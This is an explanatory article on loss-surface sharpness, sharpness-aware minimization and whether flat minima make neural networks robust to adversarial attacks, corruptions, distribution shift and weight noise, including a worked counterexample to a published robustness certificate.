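# Flat minima, sharpness and the robustness of neural networks

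## Loss surfaces, sharpness and four kinds of robustness

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training searches for weights that make the network's errors on a set of examples small, and a loss function turns those errors into a single number. When the architecture, training examples and loss function are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. The loss surface is the surface whose height at each setting of the weights is the loss. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope at each step from a small random batch of examples. Training ends at or near a minimum, a point from which no small step lowers the loss.

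A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it steeply. Since the 1990s researchers have suspected that networks at flat minima do better on examples they weren't trained on. A later, stronger hypothesis is that these networks also cope better with deliberate attacks, damaged images and data from new sources. This stronger hypothesis is the subject here. It is not obvious, because flatness concerns changes to the weights, while an attacker changes the input.

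### Measuring sharpness

Write w for the list of all the weights and L(w) for the training loss. A small change δ to the weights alters the loss by roughly

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes along each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The entry of H for weights i and j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. At a minimum g is zero, so only the Hessian term is left. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in its direction. Two common measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue, λmax, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most, and the trace, tr H, which is the sum of the curvatures in all these directions.

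Curvature describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a point, so many researchers measure the rise in loss at a chosen distance instead. That distance is the radius, ρ. Worst-case sharpness takes the most damaging perturbation within the radius, and average-case sharpness takes the mean over random directions:

S_max(ρ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

S_avg(ρ) = mean over random δ with ‖δ‖ = ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

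At a minimum, as ρ shrinks, these approach

S_max(ρ) ≈ (ρ²/2) · λmax and S_avg(ρ) ≈ (ρ²/2d) · tr H

where d is the number of weights. Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, use this fixed-length convention. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, instead add Gaussian noise with standard deviation ρ to each weight (scaled, in their preferred version, to the weight's own size). Without that scaling, the noise has a typical length of ρ√d, and the d drops out of the formula. Two papers can therefore report quite different average-case numbers for the same network at the same nominal radius.

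Both limits assume that the weights are at a minimum. If the gradient g is not zero, its effect cancels out of the average but dominates the worst case, which becomes approximately ρ‖g‖. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that worst-case sharpness at a tiny radius therefore captures different properties of the loss surface depending on whether training has reached a minimum.

### A network with two weights

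A very small network makes all this concrete. It has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = a·max(0, bx). The max is a rectifier (ReLU), a standard component that passes positive numbers and blocks negative ones. There is one training example, x = 1 with the correct answer y = 1, and the loss is the squared error. For positive b,

L = (ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the minima form a curve. The second derivatives are 2b² for a, 2a² for b and 4ab − 2 for the mixed term. At a = b = 1, every entry of the Hessian is therefore 2, which gives a trace of 4 and eigenvalues of 4 and 0. The eigenvalue is 4 in the direction where both weights grow equally, and 0 in the direction where one grows as much as the other shrinks, which is tangent to the curve of minima.

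A weight perturbation of total length 0.1 increases the loss most when it raises both weights to about 1.0707. Their product is then about 1.146 and the loss about 0.021, against 0.020 from the quadratic approximation (0.1²/2 × 4). A step of the same length in the flat direction gives a loss of only 0.000025. The mean over all directions is about 0.010, roughly half the worst case, because the curvature is zero in one of the two principal directions.

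When b is negative, the network outputs 0 whatever a is, so the loss is 1 across the whole region. The region is perfectly flat, but the network is useless there, so flatness can only be a good sign where the loss is low.

### Where the hypothesis came from

The idea goes back to 1994, when Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, proposed searching for large connected regions of weight space with similarly small error. Their argument, worked out in full in *Flat Minima* (1997), is about description length. Suppose someone has to send a trained network's weights as a string of bits. Each weight needs many digits at a sharp minimum, where a small rounding error ruins the fit, but fewer at a flat one. Each halving of the tolerated error in a weight requires one more bit, so a larger box of acceptable weights means a shorter message. By the minimum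 description length principle, a network with a shorter description is simpler and should overfit less.

They built a training method on this and tried it on 200 noisy data points, in a task where no classifier can get below 9.27% error. Ten conventionally trained networks with twenty hidden units ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while ten networks of the same size trained with the flat-minimum search ended at most 0.25 points above it.

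*On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) revived interest in the subject. Engineers wanted large batches because the work spreads well over many processors, but networks trained this way did worse on test data. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set, then measured how far the loss could rise inside a small box around the final weights. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, this sharpness score rose from 8.7 with small batches to 925 with large ones, and test accuracy fell from 89.2% to 87.3%. They argued that noise in small-batch gradients knocks the weights out of narrow basins, while large-batch training settles in whichever basin it reaches. The large-batch minima were steep in only around 5% of directions, much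 as the two-weight network is steep in one direction and level in the other.

The drop in accuracy did not track the rise in sharpness. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the sharpness score rose from 1.2 to 205, but accuracy fell by just 0.2 points. The link to batch size also turned out to be weaker than it first appeared. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes two replies. Hoffer and colleagues, in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), traced the gap to the smaller number of weight updates in large-batch training, and closed it by adjusting that number. Goyal and colleagues trained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with batches of up to 8,192 and lost no accuracy. Neither reply settles whether sharpness itself reduced accuracy in the networks that Keskar and colleagues trained.

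Researchers soon extended this work from test accuracy to robustness. In *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2018) trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue directly. They then attacked the trained networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.

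| Batch size | Largest eigenvalue (training loss) | Test accuracy | Accuracy under attack, size 0.01 | Accuracy under attack, size 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.7% | 42.7% | 30.4% |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.3% | 44.8% | 32.6% |
| 256 | 3.34 | 78.5% | 34.9% | 20.0% |
| 1,024 | 51.67 | 78.5% | 21.6% | 8.4% |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.3% | 16.3% | 3.8% |

This evidence is suggestive. Ordinary test accuracy barely changes down the table while accuracy under attack collapses, so whatever changed was specific to robustness. But batch size changed along with sharpness, and the experiment does not separate their effects. By 2025, researchers were building on the link. *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty* (2025) treats the claim that flatter minima generally confer adversarial robustness as an observation, and uses it to derive a score for the difficulty of training examples.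 *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports flatness alongside performance on corrupted and adversarial images.

### Sharpness-aware minimization

Batch size is a clumsy way to change sharpness. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, put it into the training objective. Their method, SAM, aims to minimize the highest loss within radius ρ of the current weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding that highest point exactly would cost far too much, so SAM approximates it with two gradient computations per update:

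1. Compute the gradient g on the current batch and step uphill by the full radius, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that raised point, go back to w, and take an ordinary downhill step with the second gradient.

Suppose the two-weight network starts at a = b = 1.1, with ρ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.1. The ordinary gradient is 0.462 for each weight, and plain gradient descent moves both weights to about 1.054. SAM first moves both weights uphill to about 1.171, computes a gradient of 0.868 for each weight there, and applies it from the starting point, which takes both weights to about 1.013.

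Foret and colleagues found that ρ = 0.05 worked well as a default. With strong data augmentation, SAM cut the test error of a wide residual network from 2.2% to 1.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 16.1% to 12.8% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100, even though the SGD runs got twice as many passes over the data to offset SAM's doubled computation.

SAM's uphill step follows the gradient, which need not be the direction in which the loss rises most. Wen and colleagues proved that, for small radii and learning rates, full-batch SAM lowers the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, while SAM with one example per batch lowers its trace. Their argument depends on the gradient aligning with the top eigenvector, which may not happen with the mini-batches used in practice.

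### Four kinds of robustness

"Robust" covers at least four properties in this literature, and a network can have one without the others.

Adversarial robustness is measured by the share of test examples a network still classifies correctly under worst-case changes to the inputs. An attacker who knows the network chooses the most harmful change to each input within a small limit, such as a maximum shift per pixel. The loss on these perturbed inputs is called the robust loss.

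*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as a network's expected accuracy, averaged over damage that occurs without an attacker. Its benchmark ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five severities each. CIFAR-10-C does the same for smaller images. Corruption robustness doesn't guarantee robustness to attack. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that networks can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. This is possible because a random change to thousands of pixels is unlikely to point in the one direction that does harm.

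The third kind is robustness to shifted data, meaning unmodified images collected differently from the training set, such as familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. In one partial exception, adversarially trained models held up better than their ordinary accuracy predicted when the test moved between neighbouring video frames. But on one of the two video benchmarks, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks still scored an average of 8.5 points lower than the same network without adversarial training.

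The fourth kind is robustness to perturbed weights. Engineers quantize networks, storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory, and analog chips add physical noise to every stored weight. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, simulated such noise in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Noise with a strength of 0.05 relative to the weights cut accuracy from 79.3% to 56.2%, but a network trained with slightly stronger noise still reached 71.0%. SAM gave the best results under weak noise but did poorly under strong noise.

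Flatness is by definition robustness of this fourth kind. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber called one of their flatness conditions a "fault tolerance condition" on the weights, and Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) observe in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the competing definitions of flatness all rely on tolerance to noise or low precision in the weights. The hypothesis is that this tolerance leads to the other three kinds of robustness. Sharpness is defined on the training loss, but users care about new data, and robustness to weight noise can differ between the two. On Tiny-ImageNet, Jacobson and colleagues found that the network with the highest training loss under weight noise had the best test accuracy under the same noise.

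All four kinds of robustness differ from ordinary generalization, which is accuracy on new examples from the same source as the training data. Most of the flatness literature is about generalization. For instance, Foret and colleagues motivate SAM with a theorem that bounds the loss on new examples from the training distribution and has no term for altered inputs.

Accuracy and robustness are easy to confuse because a more accurate network usually scores higher on every robustness test too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted data but loses 14 points instead of 5. They therefore compute effective robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted data minus the accuracy that a trend line through standard models predicts from the ordinary test score. Hendrycks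 and Dietterich ran into the same problem. ResNet-50's corruption score was about 23% better than that of AlexNet, the 2012 network they use as a baseline, but its drop from clean to corrupted images was no smaller than AlexNet's. SAM also raises ordinary accuracy, so any claim that SAM or a flat minimum makes a network robust needs the same check.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

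Flatness is sufficient for robustness if every network that fits its training data and sits at a flat enough minimum is robust. A single such network that isn't robust would disprove this. Flatness is necessary for robustness if every robust network sits at a flat minimum, which a single robust network at a sharp minimum would disprove. Either claim could be true without the other, and a correlation between sharpness and robustness across many networks proves neither.

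Andriushchenko and colleagues make a similar distinction for generalization. Their strong hypothesis is that sharpness and test error rise and fall together, while their weak one is only that the flattest models generalize well. The weak hypothesis allows some sharp models to generalize equally well. *Flatness and Generalization* (Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar, 2026) proves the weak hypothesis for a class of two-layer networks with random Gaussian inputs. It shows that when label noise is low and the network can represent the target closely, every network that fits the data with a Hessian trace near the lowest possible value generalizes. The proof covers only the flattest solutions and does not apply to inputs that someone has altered.

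Neither claim means much without a specified measure of sharpness, radius and kind of robustness. Wen and colleagues constructed a loss with four weights on which minimizing the largest eigenvalue and minimizing the trace lead to different minima. Dinh and colleagues showed that most measures also depend on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling leaves the network's output unchanged. Measures designed to avoid this can also fail in practice. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, examined a widely applicable shortcut for relative flatness, which multiplies the curvature of one layer by the size of its weights. Adding the same vector to every row of the last layer's weight matrix leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged but can make the shortcut's value arbitrarily large. Andriushchenko and colleagues limit the problem by comparing only networks on the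 same loss surface, with one architecture and one set of training points. This rules out comparisons between architectures, which a practitioner choosing a model would most like to make.

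## How a flat minimum could protect against changed inputs

A flat minimum could help against a changed input because weights multiply inputs, so changing the input can give the same product as changing the weights.

### One linear layer

Take a layer that computes Wx, where W is a matrix of weights and x is the input. If an attacker adds δ to the input, the layer computes W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ. The original input gives exactly the same result if the weights change by

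ΔW = Wδxᵀ / ‖x‖²

because ΔW times x is Wδ. All later layers receive the same numbers either way, so the loss on this example is the same too. The length of ΔW is at most ‖W‖·‖δ‖/‖x‖, which means that an attack that moves the input by 1% of its length corresponds to moving the weights by at most 1% of theirs. If no weight change of that size raises the loss on this example much, the attack can't either.

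In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, an attacker who raises x from 1 to 1.1 gets an output of 1.1 and a loss of 0.01. Raising b to 1.1 and leaving x at 1 has the same effect. The worst weight change of the same length produces a loss of 0.021, about twice as much.

However, ΔW depends on x. An attacker chooses a separate δ for every image, and each δ corresponds to a different weight change. Sharpness is instead the rise in the average loss when all the examples share one weight change.

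Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, got round this by looking at a particular family of changes. Write h for the features, the list of numbers that reach a chosen layer, and multiply them by a matrix A:

W(h + Ah) = (W + WA)h

A single A moves every example's features, each in its own direction, and still corresponds to one change of the weights. That change, WA, grows with W, so the matching measure of sharpness has to combine curvature with weight size. Their measure is relative flatness:

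κ = Σ (w_s · w_t) tr H_st, summed over all pairs of rows s and t

Here w_s is row s of W, and H_st is the block of the Hessian for rows s and t. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum.

They proved that if A is a random rotation scaled down to size s, the average training loss at a minimum rises by about s²κ/2m, where m is the number of features. The theorem requires the correct label to stay the same when the features move, since changing the weights never changes a label. In their synthetic data, relative flatness stopped correlating with generalization once the classes lay so close together that this condition failed. Adversarial examples meet the condition by definition, because the altered image still shows the same object, but an attacker picks the worst direction, whereas the theorem averages over random ones.

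### From a changed image to a changed last layer

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, extended the argument to attacks on a whole network. They split the network into a feature extractor φ, which covers everything up to the last layer, and a last layer W. A softmax then turns the logits Wφ(x) into probabilities. The argument has four steps:

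1. Assume that φ is Lipschitz with constant C, meaning that moving the input by some distance moves the features by at most C times that distance. An attack of length ‖δ‖ then moves the features by at most C‖δ‖.
2. Write the new features as the old ones plus a rotated and rescaled copy of themselves, φ(x + δ) = h + sAh. A is a rotation, and s is at most C‖δ‖/r if every feature vector is at least r long.
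3. Move the change over to the weights: W(h + sAh) = (W + sWA)h.
4. Expand the loss ℓ of this one example in powers of s.

The last step gives

rise in ℓ ≤ s‖W‖·‖∇ℓ‖ + (s²/2)κ + a cubic remainder

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to W. For κ, Walter and colleagues use a simpler version, ‖W‖² tr H, which is never smaller than the full definition. They then take the network to be at a minimum, drop the first term, and bound the remainder using the number of classes k and the number of features m:

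rise in ℓ ≤ (C²‖δ‖²/2r²) κ + (C⁶‖δ‖³/24r³) km

A flat minimum would protect against an attack in the sense that its relative flatness controls the first of these two terms.

### What relative flatness is made of

For the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the simpler κ has a short formula. The loss on one example is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class j is p_j, minus 1 if j is the correct class. Differentiating again with respect to the same logit gives p_j(1 − p_j). Each logit is a weighted sum of features, so the second derivative for the weight joining feature i to class j is p_j(1 − p_j)h_i². Adding these up over all the weights gives the trace, and therefore

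κ = ‖W‖² × Σ p_j(1 − p_j) × ‖h‖²

The first factor is the squared size of the last layer's weights. The middle factor measures how uncertain the network's prediction is. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. The last factor is the squared length of the feature vector.

Suppose there are three classes and three features, and the weight from each feature to its own class is 3 and all other weights are 0. Then ‖W‖² is 27. An image with features (2, 0, 0) has logits (6, 0, 0), so the first class gets a probability of 99.5%. The doubt factor is 0.0098, and κ is 27 × 0.0098 × 4, or about 1.06. A second image has features (1.41, 1.41, 0), a vector of the same length but halfway between the first two classes. Each of those classes gets 49.6%, the doubt factor is 0.507, and κ is about 54.8. With the same weights and feature length, the uncertain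 prediction is about fifty times sharper.

The correct label y does not appear in the formula, so the loss is as flat around a confident mistake as around a confident correct answer, and successful attacks exploit this.

Walter and colleagues use a recursion to justify looking only at the last layer. In a network of rectifiers and linear layers, all curvature starts at the loss and passes backwards through the weight matrices, so if the last layer's curvature is zero, every earlier layer's is zero too. But a large weight matrix can amplify curvature on the way back, so the recursion does not support their further claim that the last layer is the sharpest. Their own measurements on a wide residual network show far higher sharpness four layers before the last than at the last. They exclude transformers from the argument because attention can add its own curvature.

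### The robustness radius and its ceiling

Walter and colleagues call a network robust at an image if no input change shorter than some radius raises the loss by more than a tolerance ε. As long as the loss stays below log 2, about 0.69, the predicted label also stays correct, because the correct class has more than half the probability.

Setting their bound equal to ε gives the radius R. When κ is large, the quadratic term dominates and

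R ≈ (r/C) √(2ε/κ)

As κ goes to zero, only the cubic term is left, and the radius approaches a ceiling:

R → (r/C) (24ε / kmC³)^(1/3)

The ceiling exists because κ describes the curvature at a single point. A loss that is perfectly flat there can start to curve a short distance away, and the cubic term limits how fast that can happen. With 10 classes, 512 features, a tolerance of 0.1, and C and r both equal to 1, lowering κ from 1,000 to 100 increases the radius from 0.014 to 0.041. Lowering κ to 10 increases the radius to 0.071, and perfect flatness raises it only to 0.078. At that point the feature extractor matters more, because doubling C cuts the ceiling to a quarter of its value.

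The published algebra has two slips. The paper gives the radius as proportional to the cube root of ε/κ plus a term in 1/κ. That radius would grow without limit as κ shrinks, which contradicts the finite ceiling printed beside it. The appendix swaps two coefficients when dividing through the cubic equation, and solving the equation correctly gives the square root above. The cubic term also looks too small. The weights move by sWA, whose length is s‖W‖, so the remainder should grow with ‖W‖³, but the printed constant contains no weight norm. Both slips could be fixed without abandoning the approach.

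### Opazo's counterexample

The step that drops the first-order term contains a more serious error. Opazo pointed it out in September 2026, after Walter and colleagues had presented the paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. The term s‖W‖·‖∇ℓ‖ is zero only if the gradient of that example's loss is zero. At a minimum of the training loss, the average gradient is zero, but the individual gradients can be nonzero and cancel out. With cross-entropy, no example has a zero gradient at finite weights (unless its features are all zero), because more confidence in the correct class always lowers its loss.

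Opazo's counterexample uses three training points, all with the input x = 1. Two belong to class 1 and one to class 0. The input itself is the only feature, so the feature extractor does nothing and C is 1. A classifier minimizes the average loss by giving class 1 a probability of 2/3, which the weights 0 (for class 0) and log 2 (for class 1) achieve. At these weights, the slope of the loss along the second weight is −1/3 for each class-1 point and +2/3 for the class-0 point. These slopes add up to zero, so the weights minimize the average loss, even though the slope for each individual point is not zero.

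Moving one of the class-1 points from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 2.32 × 10⁻³, more than 210 times the published bound of 1.10 × 10⁻⁵. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the published formula certifies a radius of 0.0299. The change of 0.01 is well inside that radius, but the rise in loss is about 23 times the tolerance.

The missing linear term also matters in a real network, which, unlike the example of three points with contradictory labels, fits nearly every training example with high confidence. High confidence makes each gradient tiny, but it shrinks the curvature at the same rate. If the correct class has a probability of 1 − q and q is small, the gradient is proportional to q and the doubt factor is about 2q. The ratio of the linear term to the quadratic one therefore hardly depends on confidence. It does depend on the size of the attack, because halving the attack halves the linear term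 but quarters the quadratic one. The omission therefore matters most for the small attacks that a local guarantee is meant to cover.

Opazo checked this on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using the same 2,048 test images for each. For every network and image, Opazo moved the last layer's input features by a set fraction of their length in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

| Size of feature change, relative to feature length | Cases where the loss rose more than the quadratic term | Missing linear term ÷ quadratic term (median) | Repaired bound ÷ actual rise (median) |
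|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1,060 | 1.04 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 106 | 1.39 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.003 | 100% | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 98.3% | 1.06 | 38.0 |

With a tolerance of 0.10, changes within a radius computed from curvature alone raised the loss by more than allowed in 24% of cases. The test changed features, and some of those changes may not correspond to a small change in any image, so it does not measure how often a real attack would break the certificate. It does show that the missing term is large in trained networks as well as in a three-point example.

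Opazo's repaired bound, in the last column, keeps the linear term. For any feature change d,

rise in ℓ ≤ ‖d‖·‖g‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖²

where g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to its features and D is the largest distance between any two rows of W. The second term rests on a fact about variance. The curvature of the loss along a direction in feature space equals the variance, under the predicted probabilities, of the class rows projected onto that direction. A quantity that ranges over an interval of length D has a variance of at most D²/4, whatever the probabilities are. On the three points, the repaired bound gives 2.3165 × 10⁻³ against a true rise of 2.3158 × 10⁻³, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.0299 to 0.00043.

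The bound held in every case tested, though at the largest change in the table it overstates the typical rise 38-fold. It no longer includes relative flatness, because D²/4 is a ceiling on the curvature at any feature vector, however flat the loss is at the minimum. The last layer therefore has a sound guarantee, but it comes from a small slope at the individual example and from class rows that lie close together. The objection does not apply to the theorem that Petzka and colleagues proved, because a random rotation is as likely to push the features one way as the opposite way, so the linear terms cancel in the average.

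### The same predictions with a different κ

The short formula for κ has a separate defect, because shifting the rows of the last layer's weight matrix W can inflate its value. Adding the same vector v to every row adds v·h to every logit. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the doubt factor stays the same while ‖W‖² grows.

In the three-class example, adding (10, 10, 10) to each row raises ‖W‖² from 27 to 1,107. No prediction changes, but the confident prediction's κ rises from 1.06 to 43.5, not far below the uncertain prediction's original 54.8. The full definition of relative flatness gives 0.35 before and after. The inflated κ is still an upper bound on the full measure, so this defect alone makes a certified radius smaller than necessary but still valid.

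To fix this, Opazo subtracts the average row from every row before computing κ, which gives 0.71 here with or without the shift. The discrepancy is modest in ordinary networks. For five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the uncentred value started 10% to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually closed the gap. However, fixing one class's row at zero, a common convention in statistics, is enough to double κ on average.

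### Bounding sensitivity through the first layer

A different argument works at the other end of the network. The rewriting of W(x + δ) is exact for the first layer of any network, however deep, because that layer multiplies the raw input. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, built an inequality on this. Write W₁ for the first layer's weights, f for the network's output (a single number, for now), and J for the gradient of f with respect to W₁x. The chain rule gives

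∇f with respect to W₁ = J xᵀ

∇f with respect to x = W₁ᵀ J

J appears in both, so a small gradient with respect to the weights forces a small one with respect to the input:

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇f with respect to W₁‖

The next step brings in sharpness. Suppose that the loss is half the squared error and that the network fits every training example exactly. The trace of the Hessian then equals the average, over the training examples, of the squared gradient of f with respect to all the weights. Together these give

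average of ‖∇ₓf‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) · tr H

For the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the output changes at a rate of 1 as x changes. With the loss halved to match this convention, the trace is 2, so the inequality is 1 ≤ 2. It is loose by a factor of two because the trace also includes the curvature along a, a weight outside the first layer.

This argument avoids the error in the last-layer certificate. When the squared error is exactly zero on every example, each example's loss is at its minimum, so each gradient is zero without having to cancel against the others.

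Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended the inequality to networks with several outputs. They define maximum local sensitivity as the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves, averaged over the examples, and prove that

maximum local sensitivity ≤ ‖W₁‖ · √(average of 1/‖x‖²) · √(tr H)

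They also apply the inequality to every linear layer and add up the results, which bounds the output's total sensitivity to changes in the input and in all the hidden features. The bound still holds for networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, but it has an extra term.

The inequalities rest on strong assumptions. They require an exact fit to the training data, which is out of reach in practice. The resulting error is at most the largest remaining training error times a bound on the second derivatives times the number of weights. With millions of weights, little of the guarantee remains unless the fit is extremely good. The inequalities also require squared error, while most classifiers train on cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, the trace multiplies the gradients of the logits by factors such as p(1 − p), so a very confident network can have a tiny trace and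 steep logits. Finally, the inequalities limit only an average of slopes at the training points. One example in a set of 50,000 could have a squared slope 50,000 times the average, and a gentle slope at an image is weak evidence of gentle slopes further away.

The weight norm in front of the trace is another problem, because a flatter network can have a looser bound if its first-layer weights are larger. Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks for each of several combinations of dataset and architecture, varying the learning rate, batch size and random starting point. In some of these groups, networks with a higher bound on input sensitivity had lower sensitivity. In every group, the bound that covers all layers correlated positively with its own sensitivity measure, and plain sharpness correlated positively with input sensitivity. Relative flatness, the main quantity in the last-layer argument,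 showed no significant correlation.

Within a single training run, the weight norms change slowly and the link is easier to see. Chen and colleagues followed a VGG-11 network, an older convolutional design, on CIFAR-10. Once its training loss was close to zero, sharpness and sensitivity fell together, and both ended lower with higher learning rates. Ma and Ying had found a strong correlation between weight gradients and input gradients across trained networks of the same kind. The inequality gives reason to expect such a correlation but doesn't guarantee it, because an upper bound can fall while the quantity it bounds stays the same.

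Researchers have since applied both arguments to other problems. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses limits on weight gradients to bound the curvature of input gradients, so that explanations of a network's decisions don't change when someone slightly alters the image. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) treats noise in a language model's input as a change to its weights and bounds the resulting gradient by the largest Hessian eigenvalue to detect confident errors. A bound of this form holds only if the gradient for the particular text is near zero before noise is added, the same condition that failed in Opazo's three-point example.

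### The missing bound on the feature extractor

With the linear term restored, the last-layer argument still supports the claim that a small enough attack barely raises an example's loss, provided that the loss has a small slope and little curvature in the last layer's weights and that the feature extractor doesn't magnify input changes much. Of these three conditions, flatness ensures only low curvature.

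The last layer contains no information about the extractor's constant C. Two networks can have identical last layers and produce identical features for every training image, even if the features of one change ten times as fast around those images. Both networks then have the same κ, but an attack of a given length can move the faster-changing features ten times as far, which multiplies the linear term by ten and the quadratic term by a hundred.

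Measuring C separately is hard. Walter and colleagues note that a single constant valid for all inputs is usually too coarse to be informative, and that computing an accurate constant around each image is intractable. A network with a large global constant may still change slowly around the images that matter. Forcing the global constant down during training limits what an attacker can do, but often lowers accuracy on clean images.

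## Flatness and robustness in adversarially trained networks

The bounds in the previous section do not determine how much flatness improves robustness in practice. This is easier to study in adversarially trained networks, because ordinary networks fail almost completely under attacks of the usual size, so their robustness varies too little to relate it to sharpness.

### Adversarial training and robust overfitting

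Adversarial training uses attacked images in place of clean ones. For every batch, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps that raise the loss on each image, and after each step it trims the total change back to the allowed size. The weights then take an ordinary downhill step on the attacked images. Training therefore lowers the robust loss,

R(w) = mean over examples of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(w; x + δ, y)

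where ε is the attack budget. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 per pixel, on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness.

Training adversarially for too long raises a network's robust error, the share of test images it gets wrong under attack. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust error on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the robust loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. They called this robust overfitting. When they kept the network from the best epoch, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a more elaborate method with a reported robust error of 43.4%. A new method therefore has to beat an early-stopped baseline to show that it does more than prevent robust overfitting.

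### Sharpness of the robust loss

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, asked whether sharpness explains robust overfitting. They defined two measures on the robust loss:

S_avg(ξ) = mean over random ν in B(ξ) of R(w + ν) − R(w)

S_max(ξ) = max over ν in B(ξ) of R(w + ν) − R(w)

They call these numbers flatness, but a higher value means a sharper minimum. They compute a new attack on the images for each perturbed set of weights, because an attack built for the original weights would be too weak against the changed network.

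The clean loss would be the wrong surface to measure, because a change to the weights can leave every clean prediction unchanged and still move a decision boundary close enough for an attack to cross it. In their data, the average-case sharpness of the clean loss has a correlation of only 0.27 with the robust loss, compared with 0.85 for the sharpness of the robust loss.

The set B(ξ) limits the change in each layer's weights to a fraction ξ of their norm. At ξ = 0.5, a layer whose weights have norm 10 can change by up to 5. Doubling a layer's weights also doubles the permitted change, so the measure is unaffected by rescalings that alter Hessian eigenvalues. Stutz and colleagues used ξ = 0.5 for the average case but only 0.00075 for the worst case, because the robust loss rises sharply along adversarial directions in weight space.

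Their baseline was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs against seven-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255. They then varied the training method or its settings, and by default trained to the end so that any overfitting could develop. They used 1,000 test images to measure robust loss with a longer PGD attack and robust error with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of four attacks. They also computed sharpness on test images, whereas the usual definition uses the training loss. Sharpness on training images still predicted robustness on test images, but with more scatter.

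Across all these networks, average-case sharpness had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss and a rank (Spearman) correlation of 0.87. For worst-case sharpness, the Pearson correlation was 0.54. It was weaker partly because of noise. Retraining the baseline changed its worst-case sharpness from 6.49 to 5.1, a larger difference than that between many of the methods. Within a single run, both measures rose along with the robust test loss once overfitting set in. The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose too, but it did not correlate with robustness across networks, whereas it did in the batch-size experiment by Yao and colleagues. Robust models published by other groups fitted the average-case trend.

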